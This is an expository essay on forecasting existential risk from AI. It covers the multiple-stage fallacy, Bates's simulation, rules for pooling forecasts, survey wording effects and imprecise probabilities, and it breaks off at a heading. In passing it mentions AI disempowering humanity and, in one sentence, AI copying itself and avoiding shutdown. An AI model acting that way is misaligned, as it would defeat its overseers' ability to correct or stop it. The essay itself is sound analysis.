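Twelve reviewers of the report made their figures public. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest, over 77%. The table compares the original figures with those of Thorstad and three other reviewers, Ben Garfinkel, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

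| Step | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 75% | 30% | 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 0.1% | 15% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
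| Product | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 30% | 44% |

Lifland's and Garfinkel's estimates differ by at most a factor of five on each step, but Lifland's product is about 75 times Garfinkel's. The differences compound because Lifland's estimate is higher on nearly every step. Lifland's estimates are never below Carlsmith's, and Garfinkel's are never above them.

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the 44% that multiplying his estimates for each step gives. He was worried about the "multiple stage fallacy", in which splitting an event into many steps can make it look less likely than it is. Carlsmith describes several ways this can happen. When people estimate a later step, they may not fully account for what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the overall estimate. For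 example, someone who gives every step 80% will get 51% with three steps and 26% with six.

A catastrophe could happen without all six steps. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. When he rewrote the argument with only three steps, he still got about 5%, though he had become used to thinking in terms of six. Soares objected to the argument's structure because he thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive.

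### Three uncertain steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. Each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, depending on a fact you don't know, and you consider the two values equally likely. The table shows how likely each overall risk is if the three facts are unrelated, and if a single fact makes all three steps likely or all three unlikely.

| Steps with a 90% probability | Risk of catastrophe | How often, if unrelated | How often, if one fact decides |
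|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| One | 0.9% | 3/8 | Never |
| Two | 8.1% | 3/8 | Never |
| Three | 72.9% | 1/8 | 1/2 |

If the facts are unrelated, the mean risk is 12.5%. You can also get this without the table by multiplying the average probabilities of the steps, which are 50% each. The risk is below 1% in half of the cases, but your credence in a catastrophe should still be 12.5%. Most of that 12.5% comes from the one case in eight where the risk is 72.9%.

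The geometric mean of the four risks is only 2.7%. To calculate a geometric mean, you average the logarithms of the values and convert the result back. For two equally likely values, this is the square root of their product. Very small values lower the geometric mean much more than they lower the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean.

If one fact decides all three steps, the mean risk rises to (0.1% + 72.9%)/2 = 36.5%. For two uncertain probabilities X and Y, the general formula is

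E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. The geometric mean doesn't change, because the square root of 0.1% × 72.9% is also 2.7%. It therefore can't be your credence, since it is the same whether a catastrophe has a probability of 12.5% or 36.5%.

You can also reach 36.5% by multiplying, if you update your beliefs at each step. The first step has a 50% probability. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that the steps are the likely kind, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. If that happens too, the probability of the third step is about 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%. Someone who forgets to update and gives each step 50% will get 12.5%, about a third of the right answer. Forgetting to update is the first mistake on Carlsmith's list.

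### Empty galaxies

The Fermi paradox is a well-known problem in which averaging over uncertain factors does change the answer dramatically. Our galaxy has so many stars that we might expect other civilisations to be common, yet nobody has seen any. People often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life.

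In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) use a simplified example to show how multiplying point estimates can mislead. The probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you replace each factor with its average, 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of having none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

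The average number of civilisations is 100 with either method, but the probability of an empty galaxy changes. For a given set of factors, that probability is approximately e^(−N), where N is the expected number of civilisations. Because e^(−N) is not linear in N, averaging it across draws gives a different result from calculating it once at the average N. A few draws with enormous numbers of civilisations keep the average at 100, while many others have almost none.

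Sandberg and colleagues also applied this idea to published estimates by repeatedly picking one value at random for each factor in the Drake equation and multiplying the values. The median result was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million, but 30% of the results were below one. They concluded that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise anyone who takes the published estimates seriously.

### A survey and a simulation

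Alex Bates applied this method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, estimated that if someone builds AGI, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps, but assumed that someone would build AGI and added a step in which nobody deliberately tells the AGI to do something catastrophic. The average answers to the six questions were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

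Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers. The risk was below 1% in 33.2% of these simulated worlds, below 3% in more than half, and above 35% in 7.6%. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in all 5,000 worlds, converted back to a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and their geometric mean is found by averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result.

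As with the three unrelated steps, the spread in the answers had practically no effect on the mean. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was 9.65%, and multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to each question gives 9.74%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore doesn't show that allowing for uncertainty lowered the mean risk.

The 18.7% is higher because Bates also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each question. Answers close to 100% have very large odds, so they raise this average. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and 99.9% is 75%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 97%. Once the answers are multiplied, an answer close to 100% can't make up for a low one, and the geometric mean of odds gives a very low result. Bates acknowledged switching methods partway through the table of survey results.

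### Which average is the credence?

The main objection to the 1.6% is that the probability of a single event is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities in the possible worlds. One commenter on the essay illustrated this with coins. You flip a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to flip next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Your credence that the second flip will land heads should be 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two don't add up to 100%.

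Bates replied that the essay used odds, not probabilities. Using odds solves the problem in this example, because the odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, and their geometric mean is even odds, or 50%. But the commenter gave another example, in which you win a bet if a fair coin and a biased coin both land heads, and the biased coin is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you should expect to gain $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 9%, and if you relied on that figure, you would turn down the bet.

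The simulation has the same problem. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, the overall risk must be at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%, even if the risk is zero in every other case. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% therefore contradicts its own distribution.

Bates defended the geometric mean as a reasonable summary, but said the essay's main point was about the distribution. If there is a good chance we live in a low-risk world and some chance we live in a very dangerous one, funders should try to find out which and prepare a separate strategy for each.

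Such information can be valuable, as it was for the company that could test its monitoring before buying a safeguard. But the survey doesn't identify a fact about AI that funders could investigate in the same way. Another commenter imagined two respondents who both give a 50% chance of survival. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. The second respondent could learn a great deal from research and the first almost nothing, but the survey would record the same answer from both. The distribution of simulated risks shows how much respondents disagreed, so a funder can't use it to judge how much there is to learn.

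### Answers that rise and fall together

Mixing different people's answers also assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. One commenter imagined Aida, who gives every step a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Multiplied over six steps, Aida's answers give one in a million and Bjorn's give 94%. If you think each of them is equally likely to be right, your credence should be 47%. If you instead pick one of their answers at random for each step, the average product is only 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes several of Aida's 10% answers.

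The commenter thought people's answers reflect broader views of the world. If Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first step, you would trust him less on the others. The reviewers in the table seem to fit this description, apart from Thorstad, whose estimates for two of the steps are within four points of Kokotajlo's.

Bates agreed that this was the strongest objection, but found only modest correlations in the survey, mostly involving the question about alignment. Combining related steps still left many low-risk worlds. But the correlations have a large effect on the arithmetic mean, which rose from about 9.6% to about 17.3% when Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents. Some of this increase may come from differences in how the two calculations handled missing answers.

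The geometric mean of odds rose much less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. It was more sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question. A small number of very low answers had therefore pulled the headline figure down substantially.

### Pooling several people's forecasts

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when you combine several people's forecasts of the same event. You are then looking for a sensible compromise between people who may each have useful evidence, rather than averaging over possible worlds, only one of which is real.

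The main theoretical advantage of pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds is that updating with Bayes' rule gives the same result before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 50%, or odds of 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1/3, so the pooled forecast is 25%. Both forecasters then see evidence that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. This triples their odds, so their forecasts become 25% and 75%, and the pooled forecast becomes 50%. Applying the evidence directly to the pooled forecast of 25% also gives 50%.

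With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether you average the forecasts before or after updating on the evidence. The original forecasts average 30%, which the evidence raises to 56%, but updating each forecast first and then averaging gives 50%. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also change how much you trust each forecaster. The forecaster who originally gave 50% considered this evidence more likely than the other did, so her forecast should now get 62.5% of the weight, which makes the weighted average of the updated forecasts 56%. This is Bayesian model averaging, with the two forecasters in place of the models.

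Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default and says that it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large tests on real forecasts. He recommends the arithmetic mean instead for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The simulated worlds fall under this exception because we can live in only one of them.

The choice matters a lot when forecasters disagree as much as the twelve reviewers did. The table shows their pooled overall estimates, with "over 77%" counted as 77% and one reviewer's "under 0.001%" as 0.001%.

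| Pooling rule | All twelve reviewers | Without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17% | 20% |
| Median | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 7.4% |

Removing the two lowest estimates makes the geometric result more than five times as high, but raises the arithmetic mean by only three percentage points. Whether those two reviewers should have so much influence depends on why their estimates are low. The arithmetic mean loses most of their information if they know something that the others don't, but the geometric mean of odds gives them far too much weight if they have only overlooked the chance that their own arguments are wrong.

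## What do the published ranges for AI risk measure?

The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates from 0.00002% to over 77%. That range measures how much the reviewers disagreed, not how unsure each one was. Other published ranges describe one person's uncertainty, the years in which an event might happen, or how people's answers vary with the wording of a question.

### Disagreement between people

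In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They wrote out their reasons, worked in teams to refine their forecasts, and could win prizes for good arguments. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give these medians for AI:

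| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

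The tournament counted the last outcome as extinction. The experts' median probability for that outcome by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

These forecasts are out of date, since participants stopped updating them a month before the release of ChatGPT. Later events haven't shown which group to trust, because the two were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

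People within each group disagreed far more than you could tell from the medians. Half of the superforecasters' answers for extinction by 2100 clump next to zero on an ordinary graph but spread out on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold change. Their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one, and a few answered exactly zero. Thorstad's 0.00002%, the lowest figure among Carlsmith's reviewers, would not have been in the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' answers, although he was estimating a different event with an earlier deadline. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty.

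The logarithmic scale is better for seeing how differently people interpret the evidence, and the ordinary scale for seeing how differently they would bet. Someone who moves from one in 100 billion to one in a million multiplies her odds by 100,000, which should take very strong evidence. But her fair price for a ticket that pays $1 million if humanity goes extinct rises only from a thousandth of a cent to one dollar. Moving from 3% to 20% multiplies her odds by only about eight, but raises the price from $30,000 to $200,000.

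### Why the spread is not a credible interval

Leaving out the zeros, the middle 90% of all participants' forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. This range measures how much the participants disagreed and is not a 90% credible interval for the risk. If every participant had answered 3%, the range would have had no width, even if each of them expected to change her mind after another week of study. The range can also be wide when each participant is confident in her own forecast.

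The difference is easier to see with a date. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2040 and another expects it around 2060, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years. If you trust them equally, your variance for the date is

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between their means = 10² + 10² = 200,

which is a standard deviation of about 14 years. If you looked only at the two central dates, you would get 10 years, because you would miss the uncertainty that each forecaster reported.

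*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of experts who are regularly surveyed about the future of AI. Across all questions, about half of the total variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half came from each expert's own uncertainty. A range that covers only the experts' central estimates therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

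The spread can also be too narrow because people rely on the same sources. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, and four of them gave 5%. One participant suspected that others had treated the best-known published estimates as an upper limit because they didn't want to sound more extreme. If ten people take their estimates from the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

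The range of answers across AI models measures how much the models agree, not how much uncertainty each model reports. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about existential risk. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. But developers train these models on much of the same text, so their answers aren't 241 independent estimates. Each model also gave a 90% interval with its answer. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely changed but their intervals widened, mostly towards higher risk.

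Any spread also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event at Harvard chose the 40–60% band for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the kind of person who attends such an event, but also to changes in the wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Because of these differences, comparing the two medians can't show how much opinion has changed.

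### Choosing people who disagree

In April and May 2023, the institute followed the tournament with a smaller project that it called an adversarial collaboration. The organisers chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All the worried participants were experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

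Later accounts of this project give different results because some quote the medians from the start and others those from the end. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason they had changed their estimates.

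The organisers picked participants for their disagreement, so the gap of about 20 percentage points does not show how much people in general disagree. It is more useful as evidence about why disagreement persists. Misunderstanding or lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because both groups could summarise the other's arguments well and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

They also did not expect the next few years to settle the matter. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected learning the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

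The two groups were much closer on other questions. The worried group gave an 88% probability, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their median probabilities that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years were 40% and 30% respectively. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The year 2100 falls between those dates, which helps explain why their forecasts for this century were so far apart.

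### One person's range

Public figures rarely explain their ranges. Amodei partly explained his 10–25% in an interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. The range was his estimate of the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He said that it combined the risk of something going wrong with an AI model itself and with people, organisations or countries, so the 10% and the 25% each cover both dangers.

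His explanation makes the event clearer, but the quoted words don't show whether he gave a range because the risk depends on some unknown fact, because he was predicting where his opinion would settle, or because he just couldn't choose a number.

Lists of p(doom) figures can also give different estimates for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Hinton's figure as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines* gives it as 50%. A reader of both lists can't tell whether he changed his mind or answered a different question. For Yampolskiy, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 99.9% and Axios reports 99.99%. The first figure implies a 0.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, ten times the 0.01% implied by the second.

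A person's range on one day may also be a poor guide to how far their opinion will move. *The three main doctrines* lists the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks at 80% in 2023, up from 20% in 2021. That rise of 60 percentage points is four times the width of Amodei's range. In odds, his estimate of catastrophe went from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16.

### The range of a forecast date

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive often include quantiles, the dates by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a given probability of arriving. These dates form a true credible interval, but the interval may depend on a condition that others leave out when they repeat the forecast.

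The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a question of this kind in April and May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Panelists first gave a probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then forecast the year of that agreement, assuming that it happens. AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

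The median expert gave an 80% probability to agreement before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% removes the condition and gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| Date | Probability if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
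| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. The condition makes an even bigger difference at the upper end of the distribution. With a 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100, the top of a central 90% interval must be some time after 2100, or never. A headline such as "experts expect AGI between 2039 and 2065" would give the middle half of the conditional distribution, and there is a 60% chance overall that the date falls outside that range.

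These products are approximate because they multiply separate medians. Experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also expect it later if it does arrive, and multiplying the medians ignores that correlation. The forecast is also for the date when panelists agree that AGI exists, which may be years after it arrives.

The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 was about 40%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and experts had given 45.5%. The superforecasters seem to have moved to much earlier dates while the experts hardly moved. However, a panel vote and one philosopher's judgement are different tests, and only a few dozen people answered the 2022 question.

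A single survey can produce very different dates when it describes an event in two ways. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, defined roughly as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 50% chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap of about 69 years as an example of how sensitive expert surveys are to framing. None of the gap comes from doubt about when either milestone will happen, yet it is wider than the 26 years between the panel's 25% and 75% dates.

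### Changes in the question

The same survey asked about extinction in three ways, giving each respondent only one of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers:

| Event | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
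| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Extinction caused by a failure to control advanced AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for extinction caused by AI advances in general. The 2022 survey had the same two medians. Different people answered each question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. A likely explanation for the higher median is that naming a particular danger made it easier to imagine.

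Respondents to each question disagreed with one another by more than this effect. The middle half of answers to the first question covered 19 percentage points. The lower end of that range must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper end must be between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of respondents therefore gave an answer about four times the median or higher.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat. Other researchers who share his objection may also have declined, which could skew the sample, since only 2,778 of about 20,000 invited researchers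 answered. But we can't tell from his objection alone how much lower the median would be with neutral questions.

The largest known effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" and showed them examples of other probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Some later accounts mistakenly compare the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

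The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. People usually hear "1 in X" used for very rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events such as elections. Someone who means "possible, but very unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for "1 in X". The lightning example could also have lowered answers, just as a scale from 0 to 100 might raise them.

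Either way, these respondents' credence is hard to determine. By the betting definition, a person who answers 2% would pay two cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct, while at 1 in 30 million she would pay a few millionths of a cent. Someone whose price depends on the survey's format probably had no settled credence before taking it.

An employee of the institute expected the format to have less effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If a switch to odds had lowered the experts' median tenfold, from 3% to 0.3%, it would have been below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

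In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Americans gave a median probability of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean of 5% for extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100.

Several newer surveys cover smaller disasters, and their figures are much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. But the study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster would qualify.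 The tournament's 3% was for extinction, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic since 2022.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an even lower threshold, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median probability of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The superforecasters gave the higher probability here, although in 2022 they had put the risk of extinction far below the experts' figure. Their low figures for extinction therefore don't mean that they expect AI to be safe.

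## How do lower and upper probabilities work?

If you replace a single probability with a distribution, you still have to choose the distribution. Even with the uniform distribution, the probability that the bent coin lands heads ten times in a row is exactly 1/11, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no evidence for that figure.

The uniform distribution also depends on how you describe the unknown quantity, because a distribution that is uniform over one description may not be uniform over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example from climate science, in which the time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls. Suppose you know only that the ice takes between one and four hours to fall out. If you treat all times as equally likely, the probability that it takes less than two hours is 1/3.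 If you treat all speeds as equally likely, the same event has a probability of 2/3, because it covers every speed above half the maximum.

Some theorists conclude that a person with little evidence shouldn't have a single probability distribution. The statistician Peter Walley took this view in a passage that the philosopher Adam Elga quotes in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), which argues the opposite. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that someone who declines to give a number isn't necessarily confused, because she may see that her evidence doesn't support one.

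### The weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called weight. In a chapter reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, he observed that new evidence can lower a probability but always adds weight. For example, three heads from the bent coin raise your credence in another head to 80% under Laplace's rule. If the fourth flip lands tails, your credence falls to 67%, although you have more evidence.

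People who prefer a single distribution reply that it already represents the weight of evidence through resilience, meaning how little a probability changes with new evidence. The 50% for a well-tested coin, for example, barely moves after another flip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that resilience doesn't explain why someone might prefer to bet on that coin over an untested one, since a single bet on heads has the same expected value with either.

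### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability function can explain. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one marble, and each winning ticket pays a dollar.

| Ticket wins if the marble is | Number of winning marbles | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
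| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the ticket on red to the ticket on blue, and the ticket on blue or yellow to the ticket on red or yellow. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who always prefers the ticket more likely to win would have the first preference only if r > b, and the second only if b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No values of r and b satisfy both.

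The two coins can produce the same conflict. If you would rather bet on the fair coin than the bent one, both for heads and for tails, your probabilities for heads and tails with the bent coin must each be below 50%, so they add up to less than 100%.

A person who compares bets only by their lowest probability of winning will make the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem, because 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. But people may also make these choices because they have learned to avoid bets whose odds the other side could have manipulated, since someone who offers a bet in real life often knows more than they do. A model with a single probability function can represent that suspicion. Some experiments have also found Ellsberg's pattern less often than people assume. The choices therefore show that many people don't behave as if they had a single probability for each colour, but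 they don't show that having one would be unreasonable.

### Sets of probability functions

The usual alternative represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, P. The lower and upper probabilities of an event A are the smallest and largest values that the functions in the set give it:

lower(A) = min p(A), upper(A) = max p(A), for all p in P.

(If the values approach a limit without reaching it, you use the limit.) It follows that upper(A) = 1 − lower(not A). For example, if your lower and upper probabilities for a catastrophe are 5% and 20%, those for no catastrophe must be 80% and 95%.

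You can think of the set as a committee whose members each have an exact credence. When you learn something, every member updates by Bayes' rule, and the smallest and largest of their new credences are your new lower and upper probabilities.

The two bounds leave out some of what the committee believes. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each have bounds of 0 and 2/3. Every member of the committee gives the two colours a combined probability of exactly 2/3, because a member who expects more blue marbles expects fewer yellow ones. The bounds for each colour alone would allow a combined probability anywhere from 0 to 1.

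Bounds can also come from exact probabilities if you don't know how two events are related. If A has probability p and B has probability q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q).

Two events with probabilities of 60% and 70% have a 30% to 60% chance of both happening. Multiplying the probabilities gives 42%, which is correct only if the events are independent. If three steps to a catastrophe each have an average probability of 50%, the chance that all three happen is between 0% and 50%. Carlsmith avoids this problem by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

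Supporters of sets also use them to represent disagreement. Suppose two experts agree that a pair of systems fail independently, but one gives each system a 1/3 chance of failing and the other gives 2/3. If you average their probabilities, each system has a 1/2 chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 5/18, or 28%. Independence would require 25%, so the average no longer treats the failures as independent, even though both experts do. A set containing both experts' probability functions preserves this agreement, because each function in it treats the failures as independent. However, if you think either expert might be right, 28% is sensible, because one failure is evidence for the more pessimistic expert and so makes the other failure more likely.

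Theorists disagree about what the set describes. On a view often attributed to the statistician I. J. Good, you have an exact credence but can't fully observe it, so the set contains the values it might have. Levi thought that your belief itself could be indeterminate, even if you knew your own mind perfectly. Only Levi's view helps explain the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn problem. If you had an exact but hidden credence, your choices should still fit some single probability function, but no such function fits those usual choices.

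### Buying and selling prices

The betting definition of credence gives you a single fair price for a ticket. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, de Finetti in effect assumed that if you won't buy a ticket at some price, you must be happy to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley later built a detailed theory without it.

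On Walley's reading, your lower probability for an event is the highest price you would pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and your upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell one. In Miranda's (2012) more exact definition, you would buy at any price below the lower one and sell at any price above the upper one. With bounds of 5% and 20%, you would buy for less than 5 cents and sell for more than 20. At 10 cents you might do neither. *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models* explains that a single probability, by contrast, commits you to buying or selling at almost any price.

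Declining to trade at 10 cents is different from being indifferent. If your credence is exactly 10%, you are indifferent at 10 cents and will buy if the price drops to 9. With bounds of 5% and 20%, you can decline to buy at either price.

Ngo's bid-ask spreads resemble lower and upper probabilities, but he uses them to protect himself against traders who may be better informed. In Walley's theory, your buying and selling prices can be far apart even if nobody knows more than you do.

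Like single credences, these prices must not expose you to a sure loss. Walley's theory requires you to refuse any bet that can only lose and accept any bet that can only win. It also requires you to accept any positive multiple of a bet you accept, and any combination of such bets. Your buying prices meet these conditions if and only if there is a set of probability functions for which each price is the bet's lowest expected value across the set. This justifies using sets in much the same way that the betting argument justifies single probabilities, although different sets can produce the same prices.

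### The imprecise beta model

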